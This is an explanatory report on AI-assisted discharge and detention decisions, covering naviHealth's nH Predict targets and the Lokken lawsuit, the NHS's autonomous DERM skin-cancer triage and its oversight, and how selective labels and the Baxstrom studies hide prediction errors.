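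According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth's 2022 target for coordinators was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the software predicted. In 2023 the company narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target was to keep their combined stays under 101 days.

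A coordinator who allowed one of those patients ten extra days would have to cut a total of nine days from the other nine patients' stays. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If a patient with a 15-day prediction returned to hospital on day 5, the coordinator's total would fall by ten days, which would help the coordinator meet the target even though the outcome was bad for the patient.

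A coordinator could also miss the target through chance alone. Suppose a coordinator has 400 patients a year, and their stays average 17 days, exactly as predicted, with a standard deviation of 8 days. The predicted total is 400 × 17 = 6,800 days. If the stays vary independently, the standard deviation of the actual total is

8 × √400 = 160 days.

A 1% margin allows only 68 extra days, so the coordinator would exceed it in about one year out of three. With a 3% margin, or 204 days, this would happen in about one year out of ten. These numbers are invented, but they show how strict a 1% limit is even when the forecast has no bias.

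Coordinators can shorten some stays in ways that help patients, such as by arranging a wheelchair ramp or home nursing earlier. After that, the main way left to meet their target is to stop requesting more days for patients who recover slowly. The software can still allow exceptions, but the target turns its forecast into a rule by counting each exception against the employee who requests it.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing goals that included the length-of-stay target, though she had also missed paperwork deadlines. Other former employees said managers questioned coordinators who repeatedly asked for longer stays. One training document suggested this reply to a nurse who objected that a patient was unsafe to leave: "Why would this patient be any different?" A company spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence from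 the nursing home.

The company also said that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. But a staff presentation compared coordinators' results with the target month by month, and a group total can only change if individual patients' stays change. The documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but the evidence that managers punished people for missing it is weaker because it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

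Winning an appeal did not always end the pressure to leave. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could begin another review. The company said repeated denials can be justified, for example when an obstacle to going home has been removed. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery in 2022, won two appeals and lost a third within days. He went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him to hospital, where he spent three weeks with bacterial meningitis. No one knows whether a longer stay would have prevented the infection, but staff at the facility might have noticed his decline sooner.

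### UnitedHealth's defence

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It told the court that only physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the software. The company says the prediction helps coordinators and families prepare for the patient's return home. Several former employees who criticised naviHealth agreed that the software was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

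The target could have shortened stays even if this defence is true. A physician may make every denial, but the prediction helps determine when the physician receives the case, and a coordinator with a target to meet decides whether to refer it. Medical directors' decisions also depend on what they read. When staff complained about a medical director who kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of that complaint and that it trains medical directors to read every document.

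The change in the target from 3% to 1% can be used to test the defence. If physicians judged each case independently, stays should have ended no closer to the predicted dates in 2023 than in 2022, unless something else changed. A sudden shift towards those dates would suggest that the target mattered, much as the moving "magic day" did in the long-term care hospitals. By late 2023, naviHealth had published no study of how the software performed in practice.

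### Denials before and after naviHealth

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained figures on prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for care. The table shows the share of admission requests that each insurer initially denied.

| Insurer and type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
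| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold from 2019 to 2022. Given the number of requests, that works out to an increase from about 3,000 denials to about 34,000. Senate staff describe 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests.

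The figures cannot show that nH Predict caused the rise. They cover refusals to admit patients, whereas the disputes over predicted dates concern patients who were already in a facility. The timing is unclear, because UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some of this work for it in July 2019. UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other automation at the time. In 2021, one of its committees learned that a different model had increased denials in testing, which the company attributed to finding evidence that reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved that model the following month.

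The rest of the table gives more reason for doubt. UnitedHealthcare's denials also rose steeply for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care, where the company says it does not use nH Predict. Humana had been a naviHealth customer since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS denied a larger share of these requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year. This pattern suggests that UnitedHealthcare's denials rose more because of a change in its own policy, in which naviHealth may have played a part, than because of nH Predict.

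### What a 90% reversal rate means

The plaintiffs in the Lokken case allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The first number does not show that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, although many people have read it that way.

Suppose that patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials and win 90% of the appeals, which makes 200 appeals and 180 reversals. If the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, 180 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were correct. The total number of wrong denials could still be 10,000, an error rate of 10%, or 60,000, an error rate of 60%. The appeals alone establish only that at least 180 denials, or 0.18%, were wrong.

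The two rates probably differ, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal than others who were denied. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, from the health policy organisation KFF, suggests that insurers may also reverse a denial in their own interest, to keep it from reaching an outside reviewer whose disagreement could lower the plan's quality rating.

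nH Predict estimates days and a physician issues the denial, so even the true share of wrong denials would not be the software's error rate. Suppose the software makes predictions for 1,000 patients and 100 of them receive denials, 90 of which are wrong. Then 90% of the denials are wrong, but they affect 9% of the patients. Measuring the software's error would require comparing its predictions with how long patients needed care.

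The 0.2% figure is also doubtful for this kind of decision. STAT reports more than 227,000 fast-track appeals in 2022 against Medicare Advantage plans that had ended rehabilitation coverage. If those were 0.2% of such denials, the plans would have issued over 113 million denials in a programme with about 31 million members. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) gives a much higher appeal rate for admissions to skilled nursing facilities. It summarises a federal inspector general's review of 19 insurers, which found that patients and providers appealed 18% of denials in June 2024 and that insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed.

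Still, insurers reverse most denials when someone appeals. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), the inspector general found that insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials. The AHA represents hospitals, which have their own interest in moving patients on quickly, but the figure comes from the inspector general.

A low appeal rate also weakens the insurer's incentive to avoid mistakes. With 18% of denials appealed and 95% of those reversed, about 17 in every 100 denials are overturned and 83 stand. If each denial saves $5,000, the insurer gives back about $85,000 of the $500,000 saved on 100 denials and keeps the rest, whether or not the other 83 denials were correct. By the plaintiffs' figures, it would keep more than 99% of the savings.

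### The Lokken case

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023, the day STAT published its article on the 1% target. They want to represent everyone whose UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan denied benefits because of nH Predict.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. The patients could therefore win without proving that they needed longer stays, and UnitedHealth could win even if many of its physicians' decisions were medically wrong.

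The plaintiffs measure their loss partly by what they paid for the insurance. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members overpaid because they did not get the review process they were promised. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised this defence too late.

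Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the defence on September 1, 2026, according to a minute entry from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). She gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their expert evidence. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts.

### Which records UnitedHealth must produce

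Elkins's earlier *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) determines how much the plaintiffs can learn about the system. UnitedHealth had argued that many of the records they wanted were irrelevant to a contract dispute. On March 9, 2026, Elkins ordered the company to produce some of those records within 21 days.

UnitedHealth must hand over records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. It had offered these records only for medical directors. Elkins added coordinators and required records going back to November 2017, before UnitedHealthcare used nH Predict, because a change in incentives after its adoption could support the plaintiffs' claims.

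UnitedHealth must also produce documents about the savings it expected on this type of care, including those connected with its purchase of naviHealth. It had argued that seeking profit is normal business and does not prove bad faith. Elkins accepted that objection in part. She refused the plaintiffs' request for the companies' overall revenues and profits, which she found irrelevant to the damages they could claim.

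The order also requires UnitedHealth to identify the members of its internal AI Review Board and produce documents about their oversight of nH Predict. The board's checks are self-review, but its records could show whether anyone raised concerns about how staff used the predictions.

Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The company does not have to produce the software's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it, because Elkins was not persuaded that these were relevant to whether it had kept its promise about who would make decisions.

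The plaintiffs may therefore be able to show that naviHealth rewarded staff for ending stays on the predicted date. Without the underlying data, they will find it much harder to check whether that date was a reasonable estimate for a patient like Frances Walter.

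## How an AI system discharges patients without a clinician

UnitedHealth's main defence of nH Predict is that a physician makes every denial. In England's National Health Service (NHS), an AI system called DERM can close some skin cancer referrals without a physician. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), sold by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions that a family doctor thinks might be cancer.

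DERM discharges patients from the NHS's urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer, not from a hospital bed. These patients have usually only attended an appointment to have the lesion photographed. Once discharged, they lose the chance to have a dermatologist look at it urgently.

*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) in South East England, a region of about 9 million people, were due to start using DERM from autumn 2026. Another 25 trusts elsewhere in England already used the system. Skin Analytics says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers. It also says no other AI is certified to make such decisions alone under a Class III CE mark, the highest class for a medical device.

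### From the photograph to the discharge

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked at trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk. A photographer or healthcare assistant records the patient's consent and medical history, then photographs each lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. The same person checks that DERM can assess the lesion. DERM is unsuitable for children, for lesions on the palms, soles or genitals or under a nail, and for lesions obscured by hair or a tattoo, so these cases go to a dermatologist.

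DERM gives each remaining lesion one of seven labels. Three are cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma). Another three cover lesions that may turn into cancer or are hard to tell from it (Bowen's disease, actinic keratosis and atypical mole). The seventh is "benign".

DERM labels each lesion with the most dangerous diagnosis it cannot rule out, which may not be the most likely one. If a lesion is probably a harmless growth but its estimated risk of melanoma is above the threshold, DERM labels it melanoma. Skin Analytics set the thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of basal cell carcinomas, Bowen's disease and actinic keratoses. A version that missed one melanoma in 20 would still meet its target.

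If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the trust can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway. The patient receives the results with advice to keep watching the lesions and seek help if they change, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. If DERM does not label all the lesions benign, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case, starting with the photographs.

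Each trust has some say over which of the AI system's labels lead to a dermatologist. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) lists actinic keratosis, a rough patch of skin caused by sun damage, as "often but not always" one of these labels.

### The accuracy figures that NICE weighed

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. NICE's *Committee discussion* reports company data from April 2020 to November 2023 in which DERM identified 97% of all skin cancers and 95% of melanomas.

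The data covered 85,955 lesions that DERM had assessed, but the sensitivity figure is based on only 27,747 of them (32%). These were the lesions that a recent version had assessed in a hospital service and whose final outcome was known. The rest had no known outcome, were assessed by an older version, or came from another setting.

NICE also considered two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists. In the DERM-005 study, DERM had a sensitivity of 94.0%, against 97.0% for dermatologists who assessed photographs remotely (teledermatology). In DERM-003, it had a sensitivity of 96.0%, against 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient in person. Neither study tested whether the two methods were equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for DERM in DERM-005 ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so its true sensitivity could be slightly better than the dermatologists' result or much worse. The committee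 concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, which is a weaker finding than evidence that it is as sensitive.

The two studies' results differed more on specificity, the share of harmless lesions that a test correctly identifies as not cancer. In the first, specificity was 73.3% for DERM and 71.9% for teledermatology. In the second, it was 45.0% for DERM and 77.4% for the dermatologists. Low specificity keeps people on the pathway unnecessarily, which can mean an anxious wait and sometimes a biopsy.

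### What the second readers overturned

Between July 2021 and October 2022, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed every discharge DERM proposed in Birmingham and West Suffolk, so DERM did not discharge anyone on its own. The consultant reviewed each case within 48 hours and, if they disagreed with DERM, the case went to a hospital dermatologist. The table gives Thomas and colleagues' results for two versions of the software.

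| Trust and version | Proposed discharges | Overturned | Overturned, then discharged by the hospital | Cancers among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, older | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 197 | 11 |
| West Suffolk, older | 168 | 81 (48%) | 9 | 1 |
| Birmingham, newer | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 232 | 0 |
| West Suffolk, newer | 297 | 146 (49%) | 38 | 0 |

The study summarises this as readers overturning 40% to 50% of proposed discharges, and NICE repeated the figure. A reader who overturns a discharge has decided only that a hospital dermatologist should look at the case, so the figure is not an error rate. The reason may be a poor photograph, or a lesion that needs treatment but is not cancer. The readers had only the smartphone pictures, while hospital dermatologists sometimes had better ones from a camera.

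The readers overturned 1,317 discharges. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 476 of these patients, and the trusts found 12 cancers, about one for every 110 overturned discharges, though some patients may still have been waiting for a final diagnosis. All 12 cancers were among the older version's discharges. The study's discussion gives that version's cancer rate as 1.2%, but this is the figure for West Suffolk alone. The rate across both trusts was 2.1% (12 in 583).

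Thomas and colleagues concluded that DERM's results were "sufficient evidence to support the removal of the second-read" for low-risk lesions. Skin Analytics funded the study and took part in designing it, analysing it and deciding to publish it. Three of the six authors were employees of the company, and five held shares or share options in it. In a *Commentary* on the study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) rejected its conclusion. Among other things, they objected that DERM had assessed only 75% of the 14,500 referrals and that the study did not break down the reasons for leaving out the rest.

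The second readers also had a tie to the vendor, which may have influenced them, but they did not simply approve what its product, DERM, proposed. They overturned 39% of the discharges it proposed.

### One hospital's results

Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) studied DERM in their own dermatology department in the North West of England. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers the 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed in its first three months there, starting in November 2024. The hospital did not allow autonomous discharge, so a dermatologist checked each discharge that DERM proposed.

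For 711 of the lesions (58%), the patient went to an appointment with a dermatologist without anyone reviewing the photographs first. An independent dermatologist remotely reviewed the other 519, including 208 whose images had been unsuitable for DERM to analyse and 311 for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis.

Dermatologists biopsied 318 lesions from the first group and 35 from the second. Among these 353 lesions, DERM identified 95.3% of the laboratory-confirmed cancers and the dermatologists identified 88.5%, a statistically significant difference. These percentages are consistent with about 148 cancers, of which DERM failed to label seven as cancer and the dermatologists 17.

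The study scored the dermatologists on the first diagnosis they wrote on the biopsy request. They were suspicious enough to request a biopsy every time, so the result does not mean that they would have sent 17 people home with cancer. DERM also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 21% among the biopsied lesions, compared with 61% for the dermatologists. In the group without a remote review, it gave the exact diagnosis for 28.6% of biopsied lesions, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists. A system that reports the most dangerous plausible diagnosis will often be wrong about the exact one, but the dermatologists see that label, and the authors worry that it could sway them through automation bias.

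The results for autonomous discharge come from 311 lesions that DERM labelled and a dermatologist then reviewed. The dermatologist discharged 231 and sent 80 for an appointment. Four of those 80 were cancers that DERM had called benign: three basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, and one squamous cell carcinoma, which is more likely to spread. Without the dermatologist's review, DERM would have discharged all four patients. That is 1.3% of the 311, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 3.3%. The count of four could also be too low, because the study reports no biopsies for the 231 that the dermatologist discharged.

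DERM labelled three other cancers as actinic keratosis, including an invasive melanoma. These patients still saw a dermatologist, because this hospital sends people with that label to clinic. At a trust that gives actinic keratosis low priority, the patient with melanoma might have waited much longer.

The study covers one hospital and its first months with the system. Its comparison is also uneven, because the dermatologists saw patients whom DERM had already sorted and could see its suggested diagnosis. The authors acknowledge that 22% of the lesions left the pathway without an in-person appointment, which saved specialists much time, but they conclude that ending human review entirely may be premature.

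Skin Analytics does not appear to have published a reply. Its *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* sets out its general position that DERM's performance "is not in question", because an outside certification body reviews its safety reports. On this view, a new site needs second reads mainly so that its staff can learn to take good photographs and recognise unsuitable lesions.

### How NICE came to allow it

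NICE's committee at first recommended only more research. NICE said in its draft guidance that it was unclear whether DERM alone was as sensitive as teledermatology. The committee's lay members preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried about using DERM without a clinician's review.

NICE then received complaints, through its resolution procedure, that it had not followed its own published process. A panel examined whether the committee had properly considered patients' views, the likely benefits and risks, and whether precautions could make DERM safe to use while more evidence was collected. The panel decided that the committee had not followed the framework for this kind of assessment, and would have recommended DERM if it had. NICE changed the guidance to match.

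In its published reasons, the panel relied on the committee's earlier findings and cited no new evidence about missed cancers. Those findings included that DERM could roughly halve the number of urgent cases sent to a dermatologist and that there were ways to reduce the risks. The framework is for deciding whether the NHS can reasonably use promising technologies while the evidence on them is still incomplete. A product can meet that standard without anyone having shown that it is as safe as the care it replaces.

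NICE's *Recommendations* allow the NHS to use DERM for three years from May 2025, provided the company is generating the evidence NICE asked for. Trusts can pay for DERM from their core NHS funding. After the three years, NICE will decide whether to recommend it for routine use.

### The safeguards

NHS England wants trusts to inform patients and get their consent before DERM analyses their photographs. It also says a new site "should consider" starting with second reads, and can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It does not say how many cases a site must check first, or how many mistakes should delay the change.

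Both bodies ask for a second read for every patient with black or brown skin throughout the three years, because the evidence for these patients is limited. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, 94 lesions on the two darkest of six skin types had a final diagnosis, and only one was cancer. DERM referred it correctly, but one case is very little evidence of accuracy. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send these patients to a clinician, who may work for the NHS or for the company. This works only if someone has recorded the patient's skin type. In Birmingham, where recording it was optional, staff had not done so for 3,807 of 7,220 lesions.

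NICE also recommends regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy and, where necessary, a national framework to ensure local oversight. Skin Analytics tells trusts that NICE's precautions are "guidance only" for them to consider locally.

The last safeguard is an independent data oversight group. NHS England said in its response to NICE that it would establish one, and NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* (2025, revised March 2026) states that it has. The group does not appear to have published anything. Its stated job is to advise on which data to collect and how to design studies. That description includes no power to inspect the company's records or reopen a patient's discharge, so the group is not an independent reviewer of release decisions.

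### The vendor's role in the evidence

The same plan makes Skin Analytics responsible for ensuring that the data is collected and analysed. The company then submits the results to NICE, which decides whether to recommend DERM permanently. According to Skin Analytics, the government's ten-year plan for the NHS says that AI triage will be standard in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, "subject to NICE approval". DERM is the only such system that NICE has cleared for autonomous use, so the company has a great deal to gain from a favourable result.

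Skin Analytics may also have considerable influence over which hospitals contribute data. NHS England says that trusts should collect data together with the company, but Skin Analytics tells trusts that it alone is obliged to do so and that they need not take part unless they have agreed to.

Vendor-run research is common in medicine because the company already holds many of the records and public bodies would otherwise have to pay for the work. NICE has some control, because it checks progress every year and can withdraw its guidance. It also asks for a range of sites and a study protocol fixed in advance. Its plan suggests, but does not require, using national cancer records, which would provide outcomes that the vendor had no part in recording.

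In March 2026, NICE changed a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology from essential evidence for a positive recommendation to supporting evidence. NICE describes the existing comparative evidence as good but indirect. The plan still lists evidence about DERM's accuracy as essential, so it is unclear how much of a comparison NICE will expect. Skin Analytics might now gain full approval without a new study that directly compares DERM with teledermatology.

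NICE advised trusts to take into account when negotiating contracts that its recommendation may change. The rollout in the South East is due to last three years from autumn 2026, well beyond the planned end of the evidence period in May 2028.

### The cost of waiting

The case for accepting these arrangements is that the present service also harms patients. A 2021 national report counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England and 159 vacancies, and at least ten trusts had none. In 2023/24, about 120,000 of the 650,000 people on the urgent pathway waited more than 28 days to learn whether they had cancer. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer.

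Long urgent queues also delay other patients, because hospitals cancel routine clinics to make room for urgent cases. Thomas and colleagues report that about a quarter of melanomas are found in routine referrals or follow-up appointments, so the time dermatologists spend on harmless moles from the urgent queue may delay care for a patient with melanoma.

DERM is less certain to relieve the shortage. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for it, and a good teledermatology service can also reduce face-to-face appointments. DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion, so some patients it discharges will still need a diagnosis and treatment for another skin condition, and may then join the routine queue.

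Skin Analytics estimates that dropping the second read would save a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, a second read could raise it to about 98%. On those figures, if DERM can assess 7,500 of the 10,000 cases and 6% of those (450) are cancer, the second read would catch about 14 cancers that DERM alone would miss (3% of 450). That is roughly one cancer for every 65 appointments saved by dropping the second read.

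If the trust gave those 900 appointments to other people on the urgent pathway, about 54 of those people would have cancer and would learn of it sooner. A dermatologist would eventually have seen the 54 anyway, whereas the 14 would have gone home believing their lesions were harmless. Which choice does less harm depends on how long the 54 would otherwise have waited and how soon the 14 go back to their doctors.

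## Why the system's own records miss its errors

The 14 patients in that calculation who go home with an undetected cancer would count as correct discharges until someone diagnosed them. Some might return to the same clinic within months, while others might see a doctor in another city or die of something else first. A hospital that judges an AI system by its own records therefore has an incomplete count of premature releases, and it has no count of wrongful detentions.

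### Outcomes that depend on the decision

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail to illustrate the difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Because the judge chooses whom to release, the released defendants are not a random sample, and a model that is accurate for them may be wrong about those kept in jail.

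The judge may also have known something that was missing from the data. Suppose a psychiatric unit releases patients with a history of assault only when a relative offers to take them in, and nobody records the offer in a form the model can use. These patients do well at home. A model trained on their outcomes learns that a history of assault adds almost no risk, and it may then recommend releasing a patient with the same history who has nobody to go to.

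### What the hospital can count

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to assess 1,000 patients, 20 of whom would do serious harm if released. On the tool's advice, the hospital holds 100 patients, including 15 of those 20, and releases the other 900.

| | Would do serious harm | Safe to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Released | 5 | 895 | 900 |

The hospital can fill in only the bottom row. It finds five failures among 900 releases and can truthfully report that 99.4% were safe. It has no record of the 85 wrongful detentions. Its records would be the same whether all or none of the 100 patients it held were dangerous.

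One of the five failures then makes the news, and a manager lowers the threshold. The hospital now holds 300 patients, including 19 of the 20. It records one failure among 700 releases, so its failure rate drops from about 0.6% to 0.14%. Wrongful detentions rise from 85 to 281, but none of them appears in the statistics. If one unsafe release is as bad as 19 unnecessary holds, as in the earlier threshold example, total harm rises from 180 (5 × 19 + 85) to 300 (1 × 19 + 281). The manager would still have good reason to call the change a success, because the hospital records only failures among released patients and would record none if it held everyone.

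An ordinary ward can have the opposite problem. Suppose it discharges 1,000 patients and 50 of them come to harm. Of those, 20 return to the same hospital, 20 go to a different one, and 10 never seek care. The hospital records a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%, which makes early discharge look safer than it is. If the hospital also loses money on each extra day of care, it has little financial reason to look for the other 30.

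### Retraining on the same records

Vendors often update a model with data from the hospitals that use it, and they must decide how to handle the patients with no outcome. In the original example, a vendor might treat every held patient as a confirmed danger. The new training data would then contain 105 "dangerous" patients (the 100 held and the five failures), of whom 85 were safe. The apparent rate of danger would be 10.5% instead of 2%. The updated model would learn to repeat the old model's holds, and a test against the same records would count the repeated holds as correct.

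Leaving out the held patients creates a different gap. If decisions based on the old model's assessments kept every patient with an arson conviction from being released, the new data would include no one with that conviction. The vendor would have no data to correct the original estimate, however wrong it was.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, for whom the missing outcome is recovery. When doctors and families withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient might have woken up. Of 2,497 patients, 1,429 (57%) had no usable outcome because of such a decision or because another crisis, such as organ failure, came first.

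Some earlier developers counted deaths that occurred after doctors limited treatment as failures to recover. According to Shen and colleagues, a model trained that way largely learns when doctors used to limit treatment rather than which patients could have recovered. If doctors then withdraw life support because the model predicted a poor outcome, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction.

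The same difficulty affects a sensible proposal for improving DERM. Earnshaw and colleagues recommend using laboratory diagnoses instead of dermatologists' opinions, because the dermatologists often got the exact diagnosis wrong. But a laboratory diagnosis requires a biopsy, and doctors don't biopsy most lesions that look harmless. A vendor that used only laboratory results would train DERM on lesions that had already worried a doctor.

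Statisticians have developed corrections for selective labels, but these can fail when a model moves to a new hospital. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examined this problem using intensive-care data, where a laboratory result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. The researchers trained a model at one hospital and estimated its errors at three others. In a simulation, they made older patients more likely to be ill and less likely to have a recorded result. Methods that corrected only for the missing results, or only for differences between the hospitals' patients, could give misleading estimates of the model's performance.

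### The patients New York had to move

Courts have occasionally ordered the transfer or release of people whom psychiatrists wanted to keep confined, which lets researchers observe outcomes that are normally hidden. The best-known case began with Johnnie Baxstrom, whom police in Rochester, New York, arrested for assault in 1958. During his prison sentence, officials moved him to Dannemora, a prison-system hospital for convicts with mental illness. His sentence ended in December 1961, but he stayed at Dannemora because state psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital.

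In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied Baxstrom equal protection of the law by holding him without a proper review or the jury trial that state law offered. A jury then decided that he did not need to be in hospital. Steadman recounts in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* that Baxstrom left in May 1966 and died the next month during epileptic seizures.

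The ruling led New York to move nearly 1,000 other patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary state mental hospitals, where staff were afraid of them. Monahan reports in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* that the ordinary hospitals set up secure wards and taught staff judo, but hardly needed either. *Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reports that within a year these hospitals had released more than 200 of the patients and had certified only seven as too dangerous to stay.

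Henry Steadman worked for the state's Department of Mental Hygiene, whose psychiatrists had judged Baxstrom too dangerous. He and his colleagues, including Joseph Cocozza, began a longer follow-up in 1970. They collected the hospital records of all 967 patients on their list and analysed 246 in detail (199 men chosen at random and all 47 women).

About 20% of these 246 patients had some record of assault in the four years after the transfer. The hospitals released 121 of them into the community, for an average of almost two and a half years. Police arrested 21 of the 121, and courts convicted nine. Monahan notes that only one of the convictions was for a violent act. Of all 967 patients, 26 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane.

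In *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, Steadman (2000) later summarised the result as about four patients wrongly judged dangerous for every one judged correctly. He added that others had sometimes "heatedly contested" this conclusion.

### How far the Baxstrom figures go

Steadman and Keveles (1972), in *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients*, found that four years after the transfer, about half the patients were still in ordinary mental hospitals, 27% were in the community and 14% had died. Supervision and medication may have prevented some assaults, so a patient with no recorded assault might not have been safe at home.

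Selective labels also affect the 121 patients who did go home, because hospital staff chose them. This may matter less than it seems, since Steadman found that patients with a record of assault went home almost as often as those without one, and that having someone outside who had stayed interested in them made more difference. Arrest records also omit the many violent crimes that victims never report to the police.

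The patients' average age at the transfer was 47, and they had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane. Steadman warned that they did not resemble the younger patients such hospitals were admitting by the 1970s, and he did not think his results justified closing the hospitals.

He also followed 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Of these, 6% had a recorded assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients, and 12% of those released were arrested again, compared with 17%. The psychiatrists may therefore have had some ability to tell the groups apart. But the approved patients were at least ten years older on average, and more of them died during the follow-up, so age and death could account for much of the difference.

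A real difference between groups may still be of little use for deciding about one person. The 26 patients who went back to a secure hospital were younger than the others, with an average age of 33, and had more serious criminal records. They averaged 9.2 on Steadman's 15-point scale of criminal history, while the men in the study averaged 6.0. Yet more than 90% of the patients who scored nine or above never went back, so a hospital that used this score to decide whom to keep would have been wrong about most of them.

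Cocozza and Steadman later directly compared New York defendants whom two psychiatrists had rated dangerous with those rated not dangerous. Courts had found all of these defendants unfit to stand trial. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* reports that, over three years, police arrested 13 of the 96 released defendants rated dangerous (14%) for a violent crime, and 11 of the 70 rated not dangerous (16%). The ratings were no better than chance by this measure, although time in hospital may have reduced the risk in either group.

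Other assessments from the period did better. In Massachusetts, a clinical team advised against releasing 49 patients, most of them probably sex offenders, but courts released them. Monahan reports that 34.7% of them later committed a serious assault, compared with 8% of the patients the team thought safe. Steadman objected that some patients in the two groups had been free for very different lengths of time. Even if the difference is real, about two-thirds of the patients the team considered dangerous had no known serious assault in five years.

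Later research used better measures of violence. The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed 939 psychiatric patients after they left hospital, using interviews with patients and people who knew them as well as official records. Steadman reported in 2000 that the researchers could place 72.6% of the patients in low-risk or high-risk groups. About 5% of the low-risk patients were violent in the first 20 weeks, compared with 45% of the high-risk patients. These predictions were much better than the earlier ones, but if hospitals had kept everyone in the high-risk groups for those 20 weeks, more than half of the people held would not have been violent.

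### Why nobody noticed

Monahan lists several reasons why psychiatrists overpredicted violence for so long. One was that they received no feedback about the people they wrongly detained. Another was that releasing a violent patient brought bad publicity, while detaining a harmless one had little effect on the psychiatrist.

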